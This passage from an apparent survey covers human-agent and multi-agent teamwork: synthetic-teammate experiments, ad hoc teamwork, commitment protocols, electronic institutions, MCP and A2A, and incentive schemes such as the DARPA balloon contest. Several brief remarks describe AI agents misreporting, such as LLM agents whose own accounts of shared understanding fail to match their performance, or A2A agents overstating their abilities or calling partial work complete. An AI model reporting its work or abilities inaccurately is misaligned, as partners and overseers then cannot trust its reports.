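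The synthetic pilot was built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Thirty teams took part, ten of each of three kinds. In the synthetic teams, two people worked with the synthetic pilot. In the control teams, a third novice flew the drone. In the experimenter teams, a trained experimenter flew it, following a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

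| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The difference in team score between the synthetic and novice teams was not statistically significant, so McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that the synthetic teams did as well as the all-human ones over a whole mission but were less efficient at each target.

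The program had trouble working with people. It had averaged 889 in 120 trial runs with simple software partners, well above the human pilots' average of 767, but its average fell to 608 with human partners. Part of that drop was technical, since the program stopped responding to its partners in four missions.

The rest has more to do with communication. Teams with the synthetic pilot exchanged the fewest updates about what each member was doing, and they repeated requests more often. Members of the other teams asked about each other's status less over the missions (from 14.2 questions to 7.4 in the novice teams), while the number in the synthetic teams barely changed (from 5.5 to 5.8). Cooke and colleagues describe this as more asking than telling, but by their own counts the synthetic teams asked fewer questions than the others throughout. A safer reading is that these teams told each other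 little and did not develop better habits with practice. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote teams, attributes the weakness of such teams to the agents' failure to anticipate, especially when something unexpected happens.

The experimenter teams offer the best support for the team view. Two novices did much better when the experimenter, acting as their pilot, asked for information and passed it on at the right moments. But the experimenter also flew better than the novice pilots, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of good teamwork from that of good flying. A better test would have the same skilled pilot follow two scripts, one with well-timed messages and one without.

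The people also had to adapt to the program. It processed ordinary typed English poorly, so the researchers gave the crew templates and told them to put everything about a target into one message. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) compared the resulting messages with those of earlier crews who had no such instructions. The earlier navigators had each tended to settle on their own order for speed, altitude and radius, and often left out limits that did not apply. In all three kinds of team, the instructed crews varied their order very little and were more likely to spell everything out. Because all three kinds received the instructions, the novice teams may have done worse than people do when they can develop their own shorthand, which would make the program's near-parity less impressive.

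Language models have largely removed the need for templates, but this does not determine whether an agent gives its partners information before they ask for it.

### Joining partners nobody chose

The synthetic pilot had a fixed crew and a known job. In 2010 Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein posed the harder problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, which is to build an agent that cooperates well with partners it has never met, without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. They compared this to strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist although they share no language.

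They also proposed a test in which the researcher draws a task at random, then a team from a pool of existing agents that can do the task reasonably well. The candidate replaces one randomly chosen member, and then a rival candidate takes the same place. After many rounds, the better candidate is the one whose teams have the higher total score. An agent that performs very well alone can lose if it gets in the others' way. The result also depends on the pool, so a high score with one set of partners doesn't guarantee a high score with another.

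One common method gives the agent a library of partner types and lets it work out which type it has met. Suppose a drone joins an unknown drone that might either sweep the district in rows or always fly to the nearest unsearched street. At first it considers the two equally likely. It then sees a move that a row-sweeper would make 80 per cent of the time and the other type only 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a row-sweeper rises to

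(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second move of the same kind raises it to about 0.94, and the newcomer can then plan to search the rows its partner will reach last. The weakness is that the partner may belong to neither type, in which case the calculation will still favour one of them, perhaps strongly.

Between 2019 and 2021 much of this research used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, fill pots with onions and deliver soup. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained agents by having each one play with copies of itself. These agents scored very well together but much worse with people. Two copies can settle on an arbitrary habit, such as always walking clockwise round the counter, and a person who walks the other way blocks the route. Agents trained with a model of human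 play, built from recorded games, did better with people.

In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to avoid the expense of recording people. They trained a varied group of agents, saved copies of each at several stages of its training, and trained a new agent to cooperate with all the copies. Because the copies ranged from clumsy to expert, the new agent learned to cope with partners of different skill and habits. It worked better with people than the agent trained with a model of human play did. In the same year, Arrasy Rahman and colleagues extended ad hoc teamwork to teams whose size changes during the task, which is closer to the rescue than a kitchen with two permanent cooks is. All these agents still had to practise the particular game for a very long time.

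A language model needs no such practice because it has absorbed many human conventions from text and can ask a new partner what it intends to do. This makes ad hoc teamwork far more practical but doesn't guarantee success. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on mazes in which each of two agents saw only part of the map and both had to agree on the moves. Many models that solved mazes well alone did much worse in pairs, even when paired with a copy of themselves. Results often improved when the stronger model began the conversation, which suggests that the opening messages set the conventions for the rest.

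*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested common ground more directly, using experiments that social scientists had designed for people. In one, each agent can make one shape cheaply but has orders only for other shapes, so the agents must trade. Some agents received only ordinary instructions, while others also received guidance, drawn from theories of teamwork, to maintain shared understanding and keep track of their partners. For agents running on Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the guidance raised the share of trade offers that partners accepted from 37 to 67 per cent, but only a third of the agents completed their orders with or without it. The pattern was similar for GPT-5.5, with a smaller rise in accepted offers.

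After every action, the researchers also questioned the agents about the task and their partners, and used the answers to score the agents' shared understanding. Agents running on Llama 4 scored higher than those running on Claude, even though the Llama 4 agents completed no trades in the basic version of the game. An agent's own account of what it shares with its partners is evidently a poor guide to whether they can work together.

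Neither set of results amounts to the test that Stone and his co-authors proposed. That test would require a working team of language-model agents from different owners, with an unfamiliar agent replacing one that drops out partway through.

### Whether "team-mate" is the right word

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to calling software a team-mate. In articles from 2020 onwards and his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that the term leads designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or reading sensors no human has. He also argues that it misleads users, who may credit the software with understanding and good intentions, and blurs responsibility, because a program cannot answer for a mistake as a human colleague can. He prefers words like "supertool". His model is closer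 to a digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but shows the photographer a preview and leaves her in control of the picture.

Defenders of the word "team" reply that it describes how work is organised and doesn't imply that agents are like people. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese counts a group as a human-autonomy team if its members depend on each other in pursuing a common goal and the agent has a unique role and a significant degree of agency. In a keynote talk, Cooke advised designers not to replicate humans and their roles. Klein and colleagues never claimed that agents were equal to people. They doubted that any foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and expected that future agents might join a team only as a young child or a novice does.

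In practice, the two sides often want the same product. The operator's display in the robot competition, with its previews and its controls for changing each step, would be a good example of a supertool. Shneiderman also treats human control and automation as separate scales, much as Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-directedness from self-sufficiency. The two sides disagree most clearly about initiative. The team view depends on agents that monitor how their partners are coping and offer help unasked, and such agents are hard to describe as tools.

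Some evidence suggests that people treat a teammate differently when they believe it is a computer. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, all the pilots were people, but in 10 of the 20 teams the other two members believed that the pilot was a computer. They gave the supposed computer more suggestions, liked it more and reported less workload in the later missions. The two groups of teams had almost the same scores, about 256 and 259. But *Two Many Cooks* (2021) cites a word-guessing game in which people rated agents as less intelligent and less likeable than human partners, although performance differed little.

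Both studies compared a computer with a person, so neither directly addresses the disagreement between Shneiderman and his critics. To test his objection, researchers could give two groups the same agent, introduce it as a team-mate to one and as a tool to the other, and count how many of its mistakes each group misses.

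## The view that designers should specify the interaction, not the participants

Coactive design needs a rating of each participant, which nobody can give for a volunteer group that arrives with unfamiliar software. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) concludes that the designer of an open system should specify the *protocol* instead of the participants. The protocol defines the roles, the messages that pass between them, and what each message commits its sender to. Each participant's owner decides how it meets its obligations.

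In *From Social Machines to Social Protocols*, Chopra and Singh (2016) argue against the habit of designing one machine to serve everybody. They give the example of a rule that physicians must see a family about an immunisation within a week if a slot is free. A booking program might satisfy the rule by serving families in order of request, but then a physician can't satisfy it in another way, such as by seeing the most vulnerable children first. If she wants to spend the week on disaster relief, she has to work around the program, which doesn't record whom she owes an explanation.

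A central machine also makes participants accountable to its operator rather than to each other. A buyer on eBay is supposed to pay on time, but if eBay grants an extension, the seller has no recourse within eBay's system. Under the kind of protocol Chopra and Singh propose, the buyer would owe the seller the payment directly.

Two design rules follow. First, every requirement must be a duty that one party owes another. "The request comes before the records" breaks this rule, because if the records arrive first, it is unclear whether the parent sent them too early or the school asked too late. Second, the protocol must not mention anyone's goals or beliefs, since nobody else can check them.

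### The life of a commitment

The basic unit is the commitment, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. Suppose a volunteer group offers to survey the streets around the school but has no charged batteries:

C(volunteers, coordinator, batteries delivered by noon, survey delivered within three hours of the batteries)

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
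|---|---|
| 09:00: the volunteers send the offer | Created, but they owe nothing yet |
| 11:00: the batteries arrive | Activated, with the survey due by 14:00 |
| 13:20: the survey arrives | Discharged |
| 14:00 passes without a survey | Violated |
| Noon passes without batteries | Expired, and the volunteers are not at fault |
| The volunteers withdraw | Cancelled, which is harmless before the batteries arrive and a violation afterwards |
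| The coordinator no longer needs the survey | Released, and nobody is at fault |

The volunteers can also delegate the commitment to a local drone club and take it back if the club fails. The coordinator can assign the benefit to someone else, such as an aid agency that now needs the survey more.

Only the debtor's own messages can create a commitment, directly or through an earlier promise, so the coordinator's agent can't bind the volunteers by announcing that they will do the survey.

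Sometimes neither side wants to commit first. The volunteers won't promise a survey without batteries, and because batteries are scarce, the coordinator won't hand them over without that promise. The coordinator can resolve this by committing to deliver the batteries if the volunteers commit to the survey. Chopra and Singh use the same kind of conditional commitment in a medical appointment example, in which a physician who sends a list of free times is committed to confirming whichever one the patient commits to.

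A record of this kind would have helped the scheduling agents that Chugh, Singh and colleagues tested, which sometimes left teaching assistants with different times for the same meeting. Two active commitments to meet at different hours would have revealed the mistake before the meeting, although recording commitments would not have produced a time that suited everyone.

### Permission, prohibition, power and sanction

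Promises alone can't govern a rescue. Singh adds four other types of norm, and each also holds between two named parties:

| Norm | Example in the rescue |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The coordinator permits the volunteers to fly over the school district between noon and 16:00 |
| Prohibition | The volunteers must not publish images in which people are recognisable |
| Sanction | If they publish such images, the coordinator will remove them from the operation |
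| Power | A shift leader can admit a new volunteer simply by declaring him admitted |

An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. In Singh's example, a system administrator has the power to admit members by creating their accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account anyway, the new member is still admitted, although the organisation may later revoke the account and penalise her. Software that didn't distinguish power from permission would have to treat either the account as nonexistent or her action as permitted.

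Because norms are attached to roles, a volunteer who registers a truck at noon immediately takes on a driver's duties and permissions, without negotiating them with every other participant. When he leaves, only some of these norms stop applying to him. He no longer has to answer calls for transport, but he still must not publish the images.

### How to judge a breach without reading the code

Earlier languages for agents defined types of message instead. KQML, from the early 1990s, had types such as "ask" and "tell", and FIPA, a standards body for agents, later published a more precise successor. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) treats both as forerunners of today's protocols. FIPA defined its messages partly by the sender's state of mind, so that an agent should "inform" another of something only if the sender believes it. This rule can't settle disputes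 between strangers, because an outsider can't inspect an agent's beliefs. The message types also didn't specify what the contents meant. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, point out that a "quote" may be the last price on an exchange or an offer to sell.

Commitments depend only on events that others can observe, so a program can work out their state from a log. *Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) presents a language for specifying norms in this way. The designer states which recorded events create, activate, discharge or violate a norm, and a compiler turns the specification into database queries about ten times as long. The paper's example is an online store of health records. If a patient allows a third party to see her data, the store must authorise that party within a day. The third party must not forward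 the data, and if it does so more than twice in a year, the store must declare it out of compliance.

In the rescue, the volunteers' offer, the receipt for the batteries and the finished survey might all carry the reference number 17. A query can then find every offer with a receipt from before noon but no survey within three hours of that receipt. Just after 14:00, when the three hours have passed, it returns number 17. If the survey arrives at 14:25, the query still returns number 17, because a late survey doesn't undo the breach, though the coordinator may accept an excuse. The query works the same way whether the volunteers used a language model, a spreadsheet or a person with a radio.

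The method works only if the log contains the relevant events. If the volunteers confirm that the batteries arrived, they can put off their deadline by staying silent, so the protocol should use the courier's message instead. A message may also be missing because it was lost on the way. A seller who has not been paid can't tell whether the payment is delayed or was never sent, so Chopra and colleagues describe a tool that lets the seller send up to five daily reminders, stopping when the payment arrives. The log is best at revealing a failure to deliver something to a party who was expecting it. The prohibition on forwarding health data is harder to police, since someone who forwards it secretly is unlikely to record doing so.

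Engineers can also check a protocol before anyone writes an agent for it. Chopra and colleagues show this with a simple purchase, in which the buyer may pay before, after or at the same time as the seller ships. In a deliberately faulty version, both the payment and the shipment could set "paid". Their checker took about two milliseconds to find that the two parties could record conflicting values, and about one millisecond to find that the purchase could never be completed.

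### Electronic institutions

Chopra and Singh let participants break a protocol but hold them accountable for it. Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra, Marc Esteva and their colleagues in Barcelona developed a stricter approach from the late 1990s. They modelled it on the fish market at Blanes, on the Catalan coast, where the auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer stops him. The market's rules let strangers trade safely without knowing each other's methods.

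An *electronic institution* divides the work into *scenes*, such as admitting buyers, holding the auction and settling accounts. Each scene has a diagram that shows who may send which message at each stage and which stage follows. A second diagram links the scenes and shows which roles may move between them. For example, a buyer can't enter the auction without passing through admission.

Software then runs the institution. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the two main tools. Designers draw the rules in ISLANDER, and AMELI enforces them at run time by mediating the agents' interactions and applying sanctions. AMELI gives each agent a "governor", a small program through which all its messages must pass. If a buyer bids after the auctioneer has closed the lot, the governor doesn't deliver the bid.

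For the rescue, the scenes might be registration, planning, fieldwork and debriefing. A newly arrived agent could propose a plan only after registering and only during the planning scene. A coordinator could rely on this without seeing the agent's code.

AMELI comes close to the machine in the middle that Chopra and Singh object to. They accept central intermediaries such as escrow agents, as long as a person or organisation is answerable for what the intermediary does. An institution would meet that condition if its operator took on a role in the protocol and had an obligation to the other participants to apply the rules correctly.

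### Blocking breaches or sanctioning them

Blocking works only for actions that pass through the software. A governor can stop a late bid, but it can't stop a volunteer from posting a photograph on a public website. Singh therefore uses access control for actions inside the system and prohibitions for those outside it, and attaches a sanction to every prohibition.

Sanctions come too late when the harm is irreversible, and they deter only participants who expect to be caught and have something to lose. If publishing the photograph is worth 10 to a volunteer and the organisers detect one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed 50 to outweigh the gain. Sanctions also depend on reliable identities, because someone who can return under a new name may escape the penalty.

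However, blocking leaves no room for a justified exception. Singh describes a network of ocean instruments owned by many institutions. In one of his scenarios, a researcher who is forbidden to publish results on her own discovers a dangerous bloom of algae and tells the press. When her breach is reviewed, she is excused because she was protecting the public. Software that blocked her message would have kept the warning from people who needed it.

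Blocking is therefore the better choice when the software controls the action, a program can recognise a breach at once, and exceptions are rarely justified. Access to a drone's flight controls meets these conditions, but a survey deadline doesn't, because software can't force a participant to complete the survey.

### What the protocols of 2026 include

Agents built on language models now have widely used communication standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to use outside tools and data. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) recounts that Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

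The July 2026 version made the core of MCP *stateless*, so a server no longer needs a record of earlier exchanges to answer a request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that operators can now spread requests across ordinary web servers, and an extension called Tasks handles long-running work. The change makes large services easier to run, but participants have to keep any record of who owes what elsewhere.

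The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a server label its tools. A post by the MCP project describes an agent that is about to delete old files. Because the tool is labeled "destructive", the user's program first lists the files and asks for confirmation. The label is only a hint from whoever supplied the tool and does not prohibit any action.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is closer to the older research because it connects agents to other agents. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026. Like Chopra and Singh's protocols, A2A treats the other agent as a closed box. The Agentic AI Foundation lists its four basic objects: an Agent Card that states what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task, a message, and an "artifact", which is the task's output. A task moves through stages such as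 submitted, working and completed. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 added stages for tasks that the other agent has rejected and tasks that need further authorisation.

An A2A task tracks the progress of work, not an obligation to do it, although it resembles a commitment. If the coordinator's agent sends the survey to the volunteers' agent as a task, it can see that the task is "working", but none of the task's stages means that the volunteers have broken a promise. The volunteers themselves report that a task is "completed", and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that A2A doesn't guarantee that the finished work is correct or that an agent's stated abilities are real. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the parties need further arrangements to give one agent legally meaningful authority in its dealings with another.

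| Part of the older programme | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing abilities | Lists of tools and data | Agent Cards |
| Permitted messages | Standard requests and replies | Standard operations and task stages |
| Authorisation | Access rules based on OAuth | Standard login methods, with permissions left to each owner |
| Commitment | None | None, though tasks record progress |
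| Prohibition | None, though tools can carry warnings | None |
| Sanction | None | None |

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for related governance features in five protocols, including A2A and the November 2025 version of MCP. None had a way to vote, preserve a minority view or refer a group's decision to a person. A2A allows anyone to define extensions, which could add such features, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for governance. Extensions could also carry commitments.

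Official standards work has also begun with identity and access. The US standards institute NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Its three aims are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). A draft from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what they may access.

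The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another. MCP's access rules build on OAuth, and IETF participants have been circulating drafts on agent authentication and communication since 2025. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a community group on agent protocols, and one of the protocols that Kang and Diponegoro studied uses the W3C's standard for decentralised identifiers.

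W3C also has a standard, the Open Digital Rights Language, that covers much of what MCP and A2A leave out. Adopted in 2018 to describe how people may use content and data, it can express permissions, prohibitions and duties, and the consequences of breaching them. So the obstacle is probably not a lack of notation. A company benefits from a common tool format as soon as it adopts one, but a format for obligations is useful only once the company and its partners agree on what they owe each other and are willing to let others record their failures.

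### Conflicting, outdated and loosely read norms

Norms from different sources can conflict. The volunteers owe the coordinator a survey by 14:00, but at 13:00 the aviation authority forbids all flights. They will breach one norm or the other unless the coordinator releases them or extends the deadline. A formal record makes the conflict visible, but the notation doesn't determine which norm should take precedence. In Singh's model, members take such disputes to the organisation in which the norm arose, which may itself belong to a larger one. This works for laboratories that have all joined the same ocean network. But two rescue organisations with no shared parent body have nobody to appeal to unless they agree on an arbitrator beforehand, so the approach still needs some of the common authority that open systems tend to lack.

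Norms also go out of date, and nobody can write one for every case. Chopra and Singh accept this and treat some violations as useful information. In their example, a physician exempts a child from immunisation because of a condition that isn't on the official list, and so saves the child's life. The authorities may later add the condition to the list. When competent participants keep breaking the same rule, that is a reason to revise it. But counting violations doesn't show whether the rule or the behaviour is at fault, so someone has to read the participants' explanations. This is manageable with a few physicians but much harder with thousands of agents that each send hundreds of messages an hour.

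In older systems, an agent made a commitment by sending a message of a particular type. An agent that uses a language model may instead write "we should be able to get you the survey by two", which one side could read as a promise and the other as a forecast. The agent may also count 12 photographs of half the district as a survey, even if the recipient does not.

Software can handle part of this. In a programming tool that Chopra and colleagues describe, an adapter works out which messages the protocol currently allows and offers them to the agent as partly completed forms. The agent chooses which forms to complete and how, and the adapter checks them before sending. With a similar adapter, a language model could chat freely, as long as only a completed form created an obligation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally for putting constraints into rules that the surrounding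 software can enforce, instead of relying on the model to follow them.

Forms show whether there was a promise, but not whether 12 photographs fulfil it. The parties could define the survey more precisely, for example as at least one image of every street on an agreed list, which a program can check. If that is impossible, they need a person or another agent to judge the result, and the protocol should name the judge in advance. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) finds a similar gap in negotiations over A2A, where security work has concentrated on verifying agents' identities rather than the substance of their agreements.

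The case for this view rests mainly on argument and working tools. Chopra and Singh describe their evaluation as conceptual analysis, in which they check rival design methods against principles they drew up themselves. A direct test would be to give agents from several owners the same joint task over A2A, with and without a layer of explicit commitments, and count the missed obligations and the disputes the parties could settle from the record. Some runs should include a rule that stops making sense halfway through, because an agent that follows such a rule may do more harm than one that breaks it and explains why.

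## The view that incentives should allocate the work

A protocol can record that the volunteers owe the coordinator a survey, but it gives them no reason to offer one. Only the volunteers know how much charge their batteries hold, how tired they are and what else they could do with the morning. Researchers who borrow from economics would therefore reward useful work and let participants decide what to take on. Participants needn't share aims or disclose everything they know, because their bids and choices reveal the information others need.

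### Announce, bid, award, report

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out an early scheme for allocating work by negotiation. He wanted to match computers that had work waiting with idle computers able to do it, without a central controller. His example was a network of sensors. The procedure has four steps:

1. A computer with a task becomes its manager and *announces* it. The announcement describes the task, says who is eligible, lists what a bid must contain and sets a closing time.
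2. Idle computers compare the announcements and *bid* for the tasks that suit them best.
3. The manager compares the bids and *awards* the task to one bidder, the contractor.
4. The contractor does the work and *reports* the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

Bidders choose among tasks and managers choose among bidders, which Smith's *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) calls "mutual selection". This suits systems whose members change, because a newly arrived drone can bid on the next announcement it receives.

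The computers in Smith's network all served the same system, so a manager could trust their bids. Rival organisations may exaggerate their costs to earn more. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey showed how an auction can remove the reason to exaggerate. Under his rule, the lowest bidder for a survey gets the job but is paid the second-lowest bid.

Suppose the survey would cost three groups $400, $600 and $900. If all bid honestly, the cheapest group wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, $600. It would still have been paid $600 if it had bid $500, but a bid of $700 would have lost it the job and a $200 profit. Bidding below $400 would change the result only if a rival had also bid below $400, and the group would then win the job at a loss. Each group therefore does best to bid its true cost, whatever the others do. The coordinator pays $200 more than the work costs in order to learn which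 group can do it most cheaply.

### Choosing teams when there are too many to compare

An auction for one job doesn't determine who should work with whom. Researchers who study *coalition formation* start from a value for every possible team and look for the division into teams with the highest total value. Three participants can be grouped in five ways, ten in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 5.2 × 10¹³ ways. A computer that checks a million groupings a second would take about a tenth of a second for ten participants and about 20 months for twenty.

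In 2009 Talal Rahwan, Sarvapali Ramchurn, Nicholas Jennings and Andrea Giovannucci published an algorithm that avoids most of this search. It first sorts the groupings by the sizes of their teams, which gives 42 classes for ten participants. One class contains the 2,520 groupings with teams of five, three and two. No grouping in that class can be worth more than the combined value of the best team of five, the best team of three and the best team of two, even if those teams share members. If this sum is below the value of a grouping already found, the algorithm discards all 2,520 at once. It searches the remaining classes in a similar way, abandoning a partly built grouping as soon as it cannot beat the best one found.

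With 27 agents, the algorithm found the best grouping in 0.175 per cent of the time the fastest earlier method took. It can also stop early and give a limit on how far its answer might be from the best. On the hardest inputs with 25 agents, it needed about a tenth of its full running time to find a grouping worth at least 90 per cent of the best.

This was a large advance in computing, but the algorithm still needs the value of every possible team. With 27 participants there are more than 134 million possible teams, and no rescue coordinator has a value for each. Jennings and colleagues point to later work by Talal Rahwan's group that used network-flow methods on much larger problems, and they expect that systems with hundreds of participants will have to use approximate answers.

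Even the best grouping may not last if its members can leave. Suppose any two of three volunteer groups can complete a survey worth 900 dollars, and adding the third group doesn't increase its value. If the first two take 450 each, the third can offer one of them 500 to switch and keep 400. The abandoned group can then make a new offer. No division of the money would prevent further switching, because every pair would have to receive at least 900 between them, which would require at least 1,350 for the three groups when only 900 is available.

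### Paying for recruits as well as results

Sometimes the organiser doesn't know whom to ask for bids. In 2009 DARPA tethered ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the United States and offered 40,000 dollars to the first team to locate them all. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) explains how the team recruited its searchers.

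The team had 4,000 dollars to spend per balloon. If it had paid only the finders, people would have had a reason to keep quiet, since everyone they told became a rival. Paying recruiters removes that reason, but a fixed fee is risky when nobody knows how long a chain of recruiters will grow. At 1,000 dollars each, five people would already cost more than the balloon was worth. The team therefore halved the payment at each step away from the finder:

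| Person | Payment in dollars | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The finder's recruiter | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| That person's recruiter | 500 | 3,500 |
| The next recruiter | 250 | 3,750 |

A chain of *n* people costs 4,000 × (1 - 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 4,000 as the chain grows but never reaches it. The team promised the remainder to charity. The finder's payment is the same however long the chain is, so nobody gains by ignoring a friend's invitation and signing up directly.

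More recruits could still mean more competition for the same balloon. Pickard and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which one of the recruits is certain to find the balloon and each is equally likely to do so. They proved that a person's best response is still to invite all their friends when everyone else does so, provided that no single person can keep half the population from hearing about the contest.

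The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours before the contest. On average, each person brought in 0.93 others, not counting those who joined alone and recruited nobody. An earlier newsletter campaign, which offered recruiters a chance in a lottery, averaged 0.26. An average below one means recruitment eventually stops, so the result depended on many starting points and a few people who recruited a great many others.

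The total column in the table also shows what a finder could gain by cheating. If he invents one extra identity and uses it to "recruit" himself, he collects 3,000 dollars instead of 2,000, and with two he collects 3,500. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this, perhaps because the contest ended before anyone thought of it. In a permanent market, people would have more time to discover the trick.

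One victory can't show how much the payments contributed, since no other team had the same publicity but a different payment scheme. The Tag Challenge of 2012 allows a rough comparison. Teams had 12 hours to find five people in five cities in Europe and the United States, using one photograph of each. *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization* (Iyad Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues, 2013) describes the winning scheme, which paid 500 dollars to a finder, 100 to the finder's recruiter and 1 dollar for each of the first 2,000 recruits. The winners found three of the five people. A rival that promised 1,000 dollars to each finder and nothing to recruiters did worse, but so did a team that paid recruiters 100 dollars. The winners gave much of the credit to press coverage and to announcing their early finds, which persuaded people that theirs was the team to send a photograph to.

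### When most of the reports are false

The MIT team received 186 reports of balloons, of which 124 were false, some by mistake and others through sabotage. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) recall in *Impossible by Conventional Means* that the team examined photographs by hand and checked whether a sender's internet address matched the place reported. Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012) argue in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* that this checking was probably the most decisive factor in the contest. They propose having recruiters do the checking, because recruiters can contact the people they invited.

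Without a penalty for passing on false reports, a recruiter has no reason to check them. Let *q* be the probability that a report is true, and suppose a check takes 20 dollars' worth of effort. A recruiter who skips the check pays the penalty with probability 1 - *q*, so he will check only if the penalty is at least 20/(1 - *q*) dollars. In the balloon contest *q* was one third, so the minimum penalty would be 30 dollars. If 95 per cent of reports were true, it would be 400 dollars, because a recruiter who skipped the check would rarely be caught.

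The recruiter must also expect to earn more than the check costs, which is a reason to halve the payments at each step up the chain. Suppose each person gets a fraction *s* of what the person they recruited gets. If the total must stay within 4,000 dollars, the finder can get up to 4,000 × (1 - *s*), and the direct recruiter up to 4,000 × *s*(1 - *s*). The recruiter's amount is largest when *s* is one half, at 1,000 dollars, and falls to 750 dollars when *s* is one quarter or three quarters. Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that halving is still the cheapest choice even if the fraction can vary along the chain.

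Their model assumes that false reports are honest errors and that the organiser can collect a fine from a stranger. Neither assumption holds against a saboteur. Rutherford and colleagues note that the leading crowdsourcing team in a 2011 DARPA contest to reassemble shredded documents failed to finish, partly because attackers kept undoing other people's work.

### People who don't want to be paid

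Recursive rewards worked much less well in the 2012 MyHeartMap Challenge, in which people searched Philadelphia for defibrillators. Jennings and colleagues report that essentially the same scheme as MIT's attracted very few volunteers. They contrast the balloon contest's financial rewards with MyHeartMap's appeal to people who wanted to save lives.

The contest itself attracted enough interest, with 313 teams and individuals reporting 852 different devices in eight weeks. The organisers offered $10,000 to whoever reported the most devices and $50 to the first person to report each of 200 devices whose locations they already knew but kept secret. Among the participants who described themselves, 71 per cent gave the cause as a motive, 58 per cent fun and 43 per cent money. About 99 per cent of the reports were correct, compared with a third in the balloon contest. A team lost its chance at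 the main prize if more than 0.5 per cent of its entries were false, and a false entry could not win a $50 prize.

The task may explain the weak recruitment as well as the motives do. Anyone driving past can notice a balloon, so a wide network of casual observers is valuable, but finding a defibrillator requires someone to go into a building and ask. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation (2012) reported that the winners relied on walking the city. An organiser could separate the two explanations by offering some volunteers recruitment payments and others only public thanks for the same search.

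Payment can also drive out goodwill. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Parents had apparently begun to treat late collection as a service they could buy.

Volunteers who map crises online have a similar objection to pay. A post on the blog iRevolutions (2011) says that paying them would go against the spirit of volunteering, and suggests passing public credit up the chain of recruiters instead of money. Rahwan and colleagues observe that people want to contribute after a disaster even without pay, so organisers can concentrate on sorting and checking what they send. The search for one missing person is different because it fails if anyone in the chain loses interest. In the rescue,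 the coordinator should probably pay only for work that too few people offer to do.

### Agents as buyers and sellers

People rarely haggle over a two-dollar job, but software can do it at almost no cost. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind proposal without experiments, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to form their own markets. The paper recommends that designers partly separate these markets from the human economy, possibly with a special currency, so that a crash among agents doesn't spread to it.

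Their remedy for inequality is to give every user the same amount of this currency and let the agents bid for shared resources. The result should pass an "envy test", devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin: nobody would rather have another user's purchases and unspent currency than their own. Suppose a medical team and a mapping team each have 100 credits, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid:

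| | Truck | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Medical team's bid | 80 | 30 |
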